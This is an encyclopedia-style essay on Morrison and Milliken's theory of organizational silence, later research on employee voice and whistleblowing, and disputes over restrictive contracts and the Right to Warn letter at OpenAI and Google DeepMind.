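# Organizational silence theory and whistleblowing at AI companies

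## Morrison and Milliken's 2000 theory of why employees withhold concerns

Organizational silence occurs when employees widely withhold information about problems where they work. Elizabeth Wolfe Morrison and Frances Milliken, management professors at New York University, coined the term in their 2000 *Academy of Management Review* article, *Organizational silence*. They argued that powerful forces in many organizations lead employees to keep concerns to themselves, and that this makes it harder for the organizations to change. In their account, most employees stay quiet because of what senior managers fear and believe, and because staff collectively conclude from those managers' behavior that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

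Since 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and rival AI companies have said that contracts and fear of retaliation stop people from warning about the technology's risks, and legislators have drafted bills to protect those who do. Morrison and Milliken published their theory more than two decades earlier, with no particular industry in mind.

### Silence, voice and whistleblowing

In research on organizational silence, a person can talk a good deal and still count as silent. Knoll (2021), in *Silence in Organizations*, a review of the field, excludes people who say nothing because they have no knowledge or ideas to offer. He includes people who agree aloud while privately disagreeing, and people who have a question and refuse to ask it. Under the definition he uses, silent employees withhold an honest judgement from those who seem able to put things right. An engineer who complains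 to friends at lunch is therefore still silent if the manager who could fix the fault never hears about it.

Voice is the opposite of silence. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, used the term "upward voice" for employees choosing to tell someone higher in the organization about a suggestion, concern, problem or opinion about work. Morrison (2022), in a sequel with the same main title, defined voice more narrowly as informal, optional, upward communication intended to bring about improvement. This definition excludes talk among colleagues and whistleblowing to outsiders.

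The usual academic definition of whistleblowing comes from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), which defines it as disclosure by current or former members of an organization of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to someone who may be able to act. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice. Scholars disagreed at the time about whether complaints made inside the organization counted, or only those made outside it. Near and Miceli included both because nobody had yet studied all the types, so nobody could say how much they differed. They also accepted that people may disagree about what is illegitimate, since a practice that appalls the whistleblower may seem correct to the people in charge. Someone who only suggests improvements to a practice they dislike is not a whistleblower. Some older definitions that Near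 and Miceli reviewed were broader and covered any activity that harms third parties or jeopardizes the public interest, so a danger that breaks no law fits them more easily.

Voice and whistleblowing overlap. If an employee discovers that a colleague has falsified a safety test, telling a vice-president is voice and, on Near and Miceli's definition, also whistleblowing. Telling a newspaper is whistleblowing but falls outside Morrison's definition of voice. Proposing a better test is only voice. Usage is less settled than these definitions suggest, since Near and Miceli themselves called whistleblowing a form of "voice". They took the word from the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 contrasted voice with exit, or leaving.

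### Why a whole workforce stays quiet

Chris Argyris, a scholar of organizational learning, wrote in 1977 about norms that keep employees from saying what they know. In 2000, Morrison and Milliken asked a new question. As Knoll describes it, they wanted to explain why employees stay silent "en masse," whereas Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos, who began the parallel study of employee silence a year later, looked at the state of mind of the individual who withholds a view. Timidity may explain one person's silence, but if hundreds of people with different temperaments all keep quiet in the same workplace, the workplace is the more likely cause.

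Knoll reports that Morrison and Milliken had noticed critical issues going unspoken in their own organizations and feared that the habit would leave those organizations unable to change. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of their 2000 article, introduced the idea with a fairy tale about a chief executive who wears no clothes. Everyone can see this, but some employees compliment the outfit and the rest whisper about it in private.

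As evidence that employees withhold concerns, Morrison and Milliken cited an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly. In their own interviews with MBA students who had jobs, 85 percent had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. These figures make silence plausible, but they don't measure it or show what causes it. The survey measured perceived encouragement, and people may speak up without being encouraged. In the interviews, a single experience at any point in a student's career was enough to be counted in the 85 percent.

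### From managers' fears to a climate of silence

Morrison and Milliken's explanation begins with top managers' fear of negative feedback. People generally feel threatened by criticism and try to avoid it. When they receive it anyway, they tend to ignore it, call it inaccurate or attack the critic's credibility. Morrison and Milliken suggest that managers may have a particularly strong need to avoid embarrassment and feelings of incompetence. They also draw on research showing that people see criticism from subordinates as less accurate and less legitimate than criticism from superiors, and as a greater threat to their power.

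Morrison and Milliken add to this fear three beliefs that managers often hold without stating them. Managers may believe that employees are self-interested and untrustworthy, a view Morrison and Milliken connect with an economic picture of workers as people who dislike effort and maximize their own gains. Managers may also believe that top management always knows best about anything important. Finally, they may see agreement as a sign of organizational health, and therefore see dissent as something to avoid. Morrison and Milliken claim only that these beliefs exist to some extent in most organizations, not that they dominate everywhere.

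A management team that thinks this way keeps decisions at the top. It rarely surveys its staff because it expects to learn nothing of value from them and would see critical answers as a challenge to its control. Managers who fear bad news do the same to avoid hearing it.

Managers' daily behavior follows the same pattern. When employees object to a planned reorganization, managers may assume that the objectors feel personally threatened or don't understand the plan, and may never consider that the plan could be bad. They show annoyance, and sometimes hostility, toward people who bring unwelcome news. If they seek opinions, they ask people who probably share their own. In Morrison and Milliken's account, nobody has to order employees to keep quiet, and managers may show hostility without being aware of it.

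Certain conditions strengthen the fear and the beliefs. Top managers who have worked together for a long time hold their assumptions more deeply and question them less. People trust those who resemble them, so managers are more likely to be suspicious of bad news from employees of a different gender, race, ethnicity or age. Many levels of hierarchy keep senior managers from meeting junior employees, and so from trusting them. Hiring top managers from outside can have a similar effect. The shorter version adds that managers from cultures with high "power distance", where people accept hierarchy and do not question a boss, may find criticism from subordinates especially threatening.

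Most of the factors in that list matter because they create distance between managers and employees, and managers trust least the people they know least. Morrison and Milliken also expect financial pressure to make managers see negative feedback as more threatening and dissent as more destructive. A company that competes on low cost heavily emphasizes control, and managers at a company facing fierce competition with shrinking resources feel they have little room for argument.

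Employees interpret managers' behaviour collectively, through what organization theorists call sensemaking, in which they talk over what they have seen at work until they agree on what it means. When management centralizes decisions and provides few channels for upward communication, employees conclude that their opinions do not count. They conclude that raising concerns is risky or not worth the effort when managers respond with resistance or denial. The outcome is a climate of silence, a shared belief that speaking up is dangerous, futile or both. This belief is distinct from the silence it produces. A later study, *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention*, distinguishes silence as a pattern across an organization from each employee's perception of the climate, which can differ from a colleague's.

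Later authors distinguished two kinds of silence by their cause. Defensive silence, also called quiescent silence, comes from fear of the consequences, and acquiescent silence comes from the expectation that nothing will change. In practice the two can blend. Milliken and Tatge, writing for the business school IESE, quote an employee of an IT company who raised a concern about some policies and was told to shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He dropped the matter out of fear, because he could not afford to risk his job. But he also described a "detached mode" in which he had become a yes-man, which sounds more like resignation.

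The shared belief spreads further when employees deal with one another more. Morrison and Milliken name three conditions that help it spread. Similarity among staff matters because people talk more to those who are like them, stable membership gives a common view time to form, and interdependent work forces people to communicate. The same conditions should also help spread a belief that managers welcome bad news. But combined with what Morrison and Milliken write about managers, they suggest that the worst case is a settled workforce whose members closely resemble each other but not the people who run the company.

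### The missed promotion

Employees can misjudge the risk of speaking up. Morrison and Milliken give the example of someone who voices dissent and soon afterwards fails to get an expected promotion. Some colleagues infer that the dissent was the reason. They did not witness management's decision, and they may be right or wrong. As the story spreads by word of mouth, listeners take the inference as fact, and many people come to believe that the organization punishes those who express negative views, all because of one ambiguous event. A belief that speaking up is futile can spread the same way. Managers ignore a few employees' comments on one policy change, and staff conclude that managers ignore all comments.

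The error arises because employees interpret what managers do from limited and often distorted evidence, much of it second-hand. So a climate of silence could take hold in a company that has never retaliated against anyone, and managers could truthfully deny having punished a dissenter without changing anyone's mind. The belief is also hard to correct from within, because once people stop speaking up, there are no critics whose success would count against it.

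Morrison and Milliken invented the example to illustrate a mechanism, not to show that employees usually exaggerate the risk of speaking up. They don't estimate how often fear exceeds the real risk. By their account, staff in many organizations have good reason to be cautious because their managers resent people who raise concerns.

### Two feedback loops

Silence tends to reinforce the beliefs that produced it. Morrison and Milliken describe a self-fulfilling prophecy that begins when managers distrust employees and exclude them from decisions. Well-meaning employees then become less committed and less trusting, which managers take as confirmation that employees care only about themselves. The managers are right that employees are disengaged but wrong about the cause, and the tighter control they are inclined to impose would make matters worse.

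Managers who hear no objections may also conclude that everyone supports the plan and that it is working. If they don't realize that they lack important information, they have no reason to look for it. Asking employees directly may not help, because people who believe that candour is dangerous will leave bad news out of their answers.

### Predicted harms and proposed remedies

The first effect of silence is worse decisions. Research had found that groups decide better when they consider several perspectives, and silence narrows the range of information and argument that reaches top managers. Errors last longer and may grow, because nobody reports that current practice is failing. Morrison and Milliken stressed the loss for what they called pluralistic organizations, which value and permit the expression of many points of view. Employees who differ from the majority are more likely to see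 things differently, so they feel more pressure to keep quiet and may suffer more from doing so.

Silence also harms employees. People want some control over their surroundings, and those who cannot express a concern feel that they lack it. Morrison and Milliken predict that this leads to lower motivation, withdrawal, resignations and occasionally sabotage. They also predict cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against what one believes. The shorter version describes a salesperson who sees every day that customers dislike a product, cannot tell his superiors without repercussions, and carries on as if nothing were wrong. Prolonged strain can damage his work and eventually make him leave.

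Problems may pile up until they are obvious to owners or creditors, who may then blame poor management. The top managers may lose their jobs, but people may still misunderstand why things went wrong.

Morrison and Milliken argue that preventing a climate of silence requires managers to work against a natural tendency. Managers must regularly ask for honest feedback, avoid punishing employees who bring bad news, and convince employees that they want to hear about problems. An entrenched climate is harder to change, because employees who have learned to distrust a system are likely to be cynical about a sudden interest in their opinions. In that case, Morrison and Milliken recommend bringing in new top managers to signal change, backing every promise of safety with action, rewarding people who come forward with sensitive information, and setting up formal channels that allow anonymity.

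Morrison and Milliken's advice to replace top managers is in some tension with the rest of their theory, which lists recruitment from outside among the conditions that encourage silence. New leaders may break with old assumptions but also be strangers to the staff, and in the shorter version Morrison and Milliken do not say which effect should be stronger. A larger difficulty is that every remedy in that version depends on managers, whose fears and beliefs start the process. They propose no role there for a regulator, a court or a union.

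The 2000 article proposes a theoretical model but does not test it. Milliken and Morrison later interviewed employees, with Patricia Hewlin, for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, published in 2003. But the research note *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects*, which used key elements of the model in a role-playing experiment, still described the model as having "never been empirically tested". The model is hard to test partly because, as Morrison and Milliken acknowledged, the cycles behind silence cannot be observed directly. Researchers must also first establish that quiet employees have something to say.

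## What later studies found about silence, and how whistleblowing differs

### The 2003 interviews

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees about concerns they had kept to themselves. They recruited the employees from four part-time MBA classes at a large city university. The interviewees worked in consulting, financial services, advertising and other industries, and had spent an average of four years in their current jobs. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable taking problems to their superiors.

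Much of what they withheld was ordinary. Fifteen of the 40 had kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, 14 about faults in how the organization worked or ideas for improving it, and 11 about pay. Nine had kept quiet about disagreeing with a company policy or decision, eight about worries over their own careers, and eight about ethics or fairness, including professional misconduct and discrimination. Seven had kept quiet about harassment or abuse, and six about a conflict with a coworker.

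Twelve people said they kept silent because they feared being labeled a "troublemaker," a "complainer" or something similar. Eleven feared damaging a relationship, ten thought speaking up would achieve nothing, nine feared retaliation such as losing a job or a promotion, and eight did not want to upset or harm someone else. Many gave several reasons. They also pointed to their circumstances. Thirteen mentioned their own inexperience or junior rank, 12 a hierarchical or unsupportive organization, and eight a distant or unsupportive boss.

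Retaliation comes fourth among those fears and beliefs, but only one person separates each reason from the next, so another sample could easily reverse the order. The fear of a bad reputation also has little to do with formal punishment. One woman at a financial services firm said that people labeled "difficult to work with" find it very hard to get any work done. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin used such remarks to build a model, which they call speculative. In it, colleagues lose trust in the labeled person and then stop cooperating, which can harm the person's work and career even if no manager retaliates.

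A study of forty MBA students cannot show how common silence is among employees in general. The students were fairly young and inexperienced, and they were recalling past events. They had also volunteered for a study that its organizers described as being about when people raise problems with their superiors, which may have attracted people who had experiences to share. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin expected a bias in the opposite direction too, because MBA students like to see themselves as people who speak up and might therefore underreport their silence.

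### Whether employees share the beliefs

Of the 34 people who had withheld a concern, 26 suggested that colleagues knew about the issue and felt just as uncomfortable raising it. This fits the 2000 theory, but each account is only one employee's impression of what the others thought. To show that a climate of silence exists, researchers need to ask several members of the same group and check whether they agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders.

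In *Speaking Up in Groups* (2011), Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar studied about 250 engineers in 42 work groups from one division of a multinational chemical company in India. The engineers rated how strongly their teammates believed that speaking up was safe and that they could do it effectively. Group leaders separately rated how often each engineer spoke up. Members of the same group largely agreed in their ratings, but group averages ranged from 2.86 to 5.79 on a seven-point scale. Engineers spoke up more in groups where these beliefs were stronger, even after Morrison and colleagues accounted for how satisfied each person was with the group and how much they identified with it.

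Some of these groups seemed to have a climate of silence while others in the same division were very open, even though all of them presumably received the same signals from top management. Climates of silence in this company were local to particular groups, whereas Morrison and Milliken had suggested that they tend to pervade whole organizations.

The psychologist Michael Knoll and his coauthors looked for shared beliefs that people are less conscious of. The management researchers James Detert and Amy Edmondson had identified "implicit voice theories", which are beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate that people take for granted and rarely examine. One is that managers feel they own current practices and will take criticism of those practices as an attack. *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, by Knoll, Neves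 and colleagues, measured these beliefs among 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organizations in Portugal. Team membership accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in the beliefs and organization membership for about 20 percent, though the two overlap because each team sits inside an organization. The beliefs are partly shared, but most of the variation is between individuals.

Where employees rated their team's manager as open, they held weaker beliefs that speaking up was risky and reported less silence. The organization's general climate had no significant association with those beliefs. Knoll and colleagues caution that they surveyed only some members of each organization, which weakens their conclusions about whole organizations. They also collected all their data at one time, as did Morrison and colleagues, so neither study can show that shared beliefs cause silence. Staying silent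 could also lead people to believe that speaking up is dangerous.

*Breaking the Silence Culture* (Huang, Van de Vliert and Van der Vegt, 2005) is the largest of these studies but has the weakest measure of silence. It used a 1997 staff survey with 136,018 respondents in 421 units of one multinational across 24 countries, and counted how often employees answered "No Opinion" to 21 questions about matters such as their last performance appraisal, local management and the company's products. Employees in the average unit gave that answer 14 percent of the time. They gave it less often in units that involved staff in formal activities such as quality management meetings, and in units where staff felt that managers welcomed suggestions and dissent.

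In countries with high power distance, formal activities were associated with fewer "No Opinion" answers only if staff also felt that managers welcomed their views. This suggests that a meeting or a reporting channel may achieve little where employees think nobody wants to hear from them. But a "No Opinion" answer may not be silence as Knoll defines it, because a new factory worker, for example, may simply not know how the company's technology compares with its competitors'.

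### Fear and futility

Knoll and colleagues also asked employees why they had kept quiet, and measured defensive and acquiescent silence separately. Agreeing with "I remained silent at work because of a fear of negative consequences" raised an employee's score for defensive silence, while agreeing with "because nothing will change, anyway" raised the score for acquiescent silence. The distinction matters because a frightened employee needs protection, but a resigned one needs evidence that managers act on what they hear.

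In the Indian engineering groups, beliefs about whether speaking up was safe and beliefs about whether it was effective were so highly correlated (0.79) that Morrison and colleagues merged them into one score. The study therefore cannot show which belief does more to keep people quiet.

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, separated voice from silence. They compared perceived impact, the sense that one's opinions can change something, with psychological safety, the belief that speaking up will not bring harm from other people. Perceived impact was more strongly related to voice, and psychological safety to silence. These findings came from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It covered 162 papers, according to Psych Safety's summary. A second study that followed people over six months reproduced the findings.

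Voice and silence also turned out to be "virtually independent," according to a Research Square summary. An employee can offer ideas at every meeting and still hide a serious worry. A company that counts suggestions may therefore learn little about what its staff are withholding.

Some evidence suggests that resignation is a more common reason for silence than fear, which would limit how much protecting people from retaliation can help. Rosen's article for industrial psychologists, *Encouraging Voice Over Time*, cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Hao and colleagues and cautiously suggests that apathy may be more common than fear, but gives no figures. Morrison's 2022 review, *Employee Voice and Silence*, describes a survey of 33 countries that found more acquiescent (resigned) silence in countries with high power distance, but no more fear-based silence.

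These results are compatible. Resignation could be so common in nearly every workplace that it does little to explain why some are quieter than others, while fear could be rarer but vary more between workplaces. The evidence so far doesn't justify treating either as the main cause everywhere.

An invented example shows why removing punishment may not be enough to get employees to speak up. An engineer suspects a fault in her company's product, and getting it fixed is worth 100 points to her. She thinks there is a 5 percent chance that managers will act if she tells them, so the expected benefit is 5 points. She also sees a 20 percent chance of losing a promotion worth 100 points, an expected loss of 20. The effort and the awkwardness with colleagues would take away another 10 points whatever happens. She keeps quiet because she expects to lose 30 points and gain only 5. Even if the promotion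 were safe, she would expect to lose 10 points and gain 5, so she would still keep quiet.

Suppose the company then makes punishment impossible, and she believes it. She now expects to lose only 10 points by speaking up, but she still expects to gain only 5, so she stays silent, and her silence changes from defensive to acquiescent. With no risk of punishment, she will speak up only if she thinks the chance of action is above 10 percent. Raising that chance to 25 percent without removing the threat of punishment would not work either, because she would expect to lose 30 points and gain 25. If the company does both, she expects to lose 10 points and gain 25, so she speaks up.

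The result also depends on how much she cares about the repair. If she thinks the fault could kill people, she might value the repair at 1,000 points. Even a 5 percent chance of action is then worth 50 points, and she speaks up despite the threat to her promotion.

Employees rarely make such calculations. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin compared the decision to weighing expected outcomes, but added that this leaves out emotion. Frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear, so they may overestimate the danger. Employees may also rely on implicit voice theories instead of weighing outcomes at all. Someone who learned at school or a previous job never to challenge authority may keep quiet even when their manager sincerely wants criticism.

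Employees are more likely to stay silent when they are unsure whether the problem is real. Suppose the company has removed the threat of punishment and raised the chance of action to 25 percent, but the engineer thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the fault is real. The expected benefit drops from 25 points to about 8, less than the 10 points she loses by speaking up. Detert and Edmondson identified another implicit theory that makes this worse, the belief that one should not raise an issue without proof or a clear solution. They were not writing about AI, but an employee who holds this belief would withhold an early warning about a dangerous capability that nobody can yet demonstrate.

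### From voice to whistleblowing

Most of this research concerns people talking to their own managers or teammates. Morrison's 2022 review, *Employee Voice and Silence*, excludes external whistleblowing from its definition of voice. According to a summary, it also calls ethical concerns the field's most significant blind spot, because the standard questionnaires do not cover raising concerns about misconduct, harassment or fraud. In the Indian study, for example, leaders rated whether an engineer "speaks up with ideas for new projects or changes in procedures," so an engineer who never reported a falsified safety test could still score well.

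The belief that speaking up is futile may also affect internal and external reporting differently. Someone who expects managers to ignore a warning has less reason to give it to them, but more reason to take it to a regulator or a journalist.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines people who did blow the whistle. To advise governments on a whistleblower program for AI, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker established the facts of each case from interviews and press reports. Where these sources left a point unclear, they reported a range, counting the unclear cases as "no" for the low end and "yes" for the high end.

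At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers appeared to act partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27 percent had a financial motive. Whistleblowers have an interest in claiming noble motives, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case. The result fits the invented engineer who speaks up because she cares deeply about the fault.

These people had the same worries as employees who keep quiet. Fear of retaliation was present in 43 to 83 percent of cases, doubt that anyone would act in 40 to 83 percent, and social pressure in 47 to 77 percent. These ranges are too wide to show whether fear or doubt matters more. Excluding unclear cases, fear of retaliation was present in 13 of 18 and doubt that anyone would act in 12 of 17, nearly the same share.

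Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organization and half outside it, but at least 83 percent made their last report to an outsider. This shift is consistent with internal reports often failing, but Beri and Baker's figures do not show that this is why people turned to outsiders.

Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27 to 37 percent), followed by unjust dismissal (20 to 30 percent). At least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent, had little or no effect on those of 23 to 40 percent, and helped those of 17 to 30 percent.

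At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers knew the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing. An employee at an AI company may have less information. Beri and Baker point out that it may be hard to judge whether a system is high-risk before anyone has released or used it. They suggest that an AI whistleblower office could advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable grounds to report.

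Beri and Baker chose their cases from lists of people who had spoken up, succeeded and become well known, and they acknowledge that this limits what the cases can show. The retaliation figures may be too high for whistleblowers in general, since a dismissal or a death threat makes a case more newsworthy. The share who sought anonymity, 13 percent, is probably too low, because people who stay anonymous rarely become famous.

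The sample is even less informative about people who stay silent. Everyone in it who feared retaliation reported anyway, so we cannot tell from these cases how often that fear stops people. The share of moral motives in the sample is high, but silent colleagues may have cared just as much and had a family to support or less evidence. To find out, researchers would need to compare whistleblowers with colleagues who knew the same facts and said nothing. Beri and Baker gathered some information on such colleagues, but found it too sparse and imprecise to publish.

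## Restrictive contracts and the Right to Warn letter, from OpenAI in 2024 to Google DeepMind in 2026

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees exit papers that barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, a Vox article, that the papers contained confidentiality terms and a non-disparagement clause. Even admitting that the agreement existed broke it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the share-like units they had already earned.

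A confidentiality agreement protects a company's secrets, while a non-disparagement clause also covers criticism based on public information. A former researcher who called a published OpenAI safety policy too weak could have broken the clause without revealing anything confidential.

The threat to take back equity was powerful because startup employees often receive much of their pay as equity and regard it as theirs once it vests. Business Insider quoted a California employment lawyer, Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called threatening to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual." Companies often pay departing employees severance in return for such promises, but OpenAI offered these employees only the equity they already had.

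Documents leaked to Vox showed how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign exit papers. One termination letter gave people with vested units 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep the units. In two cases, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a representative repeated the seven-day deadline. Another employee asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that failing to sign could affect their equity.

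One former employee declined the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then told him that he might be unable to sell his units. Because OpenAI is private, its staff cannot sell on a stock exchange and generally have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges. OpenAI could therefore have made a critic's units worth little by excluding the critic from every sale, and still said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

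Most departing employees signed, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused. He told the *New York Times* that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, and he had earlier estimated it at 85 percent or more of his family's net worth. By refusing, he kept the right to criticize OpenAI, but he still could not reveal its secrets because he had accepted confidentiality terms when he joined.

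### The apology and the complaint to the securities regulator

On May 18, 2024, the day after Piper's article appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized. He said the company had never taken back vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Business Insider pointed out that Altman's signature was on incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI almost unlimited power to take back equity. The signature does not prove he had read those passages.

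On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most past employees from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release excluded anyone whose clause was mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them. The release did not cover confidentiality agreements.

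In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any government whistleblower rewards. Federal rules forbid companies from impeding reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Removing those terms addressed only part of the complaint, since an employee can report a violation to a regulator without criticizing the company in public.

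### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter about the contracts that still applied to them. The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

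Of the 13 signers, 11 worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name, while six of the eight former employees gave theirs. Current employees may have more reason to stay anonymous because they could lose their jobs, but 13 self-selected signers are too few to prove it.

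The signers argued that AI companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems and the weakness of their safeguards, but have few duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They did not trust all companies to share this information voluntarily, because doing so could invite oversight that would cost them money. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues."

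The signatories of the Right to Warn letter considered ordinary whistleblower protection insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An engineer who finds falsified accounts can report a crime, but one who believes her employer is about to release a dangerous model after too little testing may have no crime to report. Her warning would probably still count as whistleblowing under Near and Miceli's definition, which is broader than the law.

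The letter's first commitment was that companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits. This would have ruled out OpenAI's exit terms, including the threat to block equity sales.

The second was a process for raising concerns anonymously with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organization. The anonymity had to be verifiable so that employees would not have to take management's word for it.

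The third was a culture of open criticism, in which employees could raise concerns about risk with the same bodies or the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.

Under the fourth principle, which went furthest, companies would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signers accepted that employees should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it first. Until then, the signers wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

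None of the four commitments obliges a company to act on a warning. They address the fear behind defensive silence more directly than the sense of futility behind acquiescent silence. They could still reduce that sense of futility by giving employees another audience, since an engineer who expects her manager to ignore her may have more hope that a regulator will listen.

### Objections to the letter

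The letter lists dangers ranging from misinformation to human extinction but describes no particular incident, system or decision at any company, so readers could not judge whether the signers knew anything alarming. The confidentiality rules the signers complained about could explain this, since anyone who gave details might have broken a contract. That explanation is fair, but outsiders cannot check it, because a signer with no secret to tell could give the same one. The case for the four commitments doesn't depend on what the signers knew, since an anonymous process would be useful even if nobody currently had anything serious to report.

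Another objection came from Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, who argued on X that the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, which could itself be dangerous. He also feared that it would damage the trust that allows companies to share such information with their staff. If managers saw safety researchers as likely leakers, they might stop telling them about the most sensitive work, and the researchers would know of fewer problems to warn about.

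The letter partly answers this objection. The third commitment protects trade secrets, and the fourth requires people to use an adequate internal and regulatory process first, if there is one. But the signers did not define an adequate process or say who decides that it has failed. Achiam's worry is reasonable if employees decide, but if the company decides, it can postpone disclosure indefinitely. An independent organization could decide, but the letter gives such an organization only the job of receiving concerns.

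### What companies changed afterwards

In July 2024 Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. It said it was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In its safety policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised that no such clause would prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the clause existed. This promise comes close to the letter's first commitment and also rules out the secrecy that surrounded OpenAI's agreements.

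OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that same month. A public policy lets applicants, journalists and lawyers compare a company's promises with its contracts. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, began a campaign with other organizations to persuade the rest of the industry to do the same.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, included whistleblowing in its ratings of AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025 found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and had done so only after the press exposed its non-disparagement terms. Such ratings are based mostly on what outsiders can read, so they cannot establish whether employees trust a reporting channel. The survey by Huang and colleagues suggests that a channel employees do not trust may achieve little.

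### The dispute at Google DeepMind

More than two years after the letter, a similar dispute broke out at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. It began with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She objected to Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud-computing contract with Israel, and to an April 2026 agreement letting the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose."

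Liguori first tried to change Google's course from within. Breese (2026) recounts in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori wrote to her immediate colleagues and asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. By her account, posts containing the word "genocide" disappeared because they broke a rule against aggressive language. She and more than 600 colleagues also unsuccessfully petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against the Pentagon agreement. She resigned on October 20, 2026.

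She then criticized Google publicly, although her contract barred her for life from doing so. She told Breese she had always been prepared for Google to fire her for her activism, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different."

Her interview with the BBC prompted other British employees to check their contracts, and some found similar clauses. On November 3 the *Washington Post* reported on the dispute after reviewing one contract and interviewing two current employees. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that the two stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. The contract set no end date for the ban. One employee said that dozens of people had joined a discussion of the contracts on an internal platform. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), from the Polish technology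 site Spider's Web, reports that some criticized the clause openly and others posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*.

Staff asked Google to delete the clause from existing contracts. Google had already changed its contracts for new hires so that the ban on criticism ends when they leave. An executive also told British staff that the company would not enforce the ban against people who had left. A spokesperson told the *Post* that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility," and the company pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns.

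Both of Google's concessions apply to people after they leave. As reported, neither permits current employees to criticize the company in public. Google also did less than OpenAI, which in 2024 released most of its former employees from their promise. Google left the promise in the old contracts and said it would not enforce it. A future executive could decide to enforce it, and a former employee who had relied on the assurance might have to argue in court that it was binding.

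One of the anonymous employees thought the clause worked whether or not Google could enforce it. "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people," the employee said, as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. It is unclear how much of the clause would survive in court. British law protects some public-interest disclosures, even by former employees, but Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) cautions that it does not protect all public criticism. Google has not disclosed how many people have the lifetime clause in their contracts.

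Deleting the clause would achieve less than some staff seem to hope. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) quotes an employee who said that the public "deserves to know" about AI's harms and that people often learn of them only when staff speak out. But confidentiality terms would probably still cover harms known only inside the company. The change would help people like Liguori, whose main complaints concerned contracts that the press had already reported.

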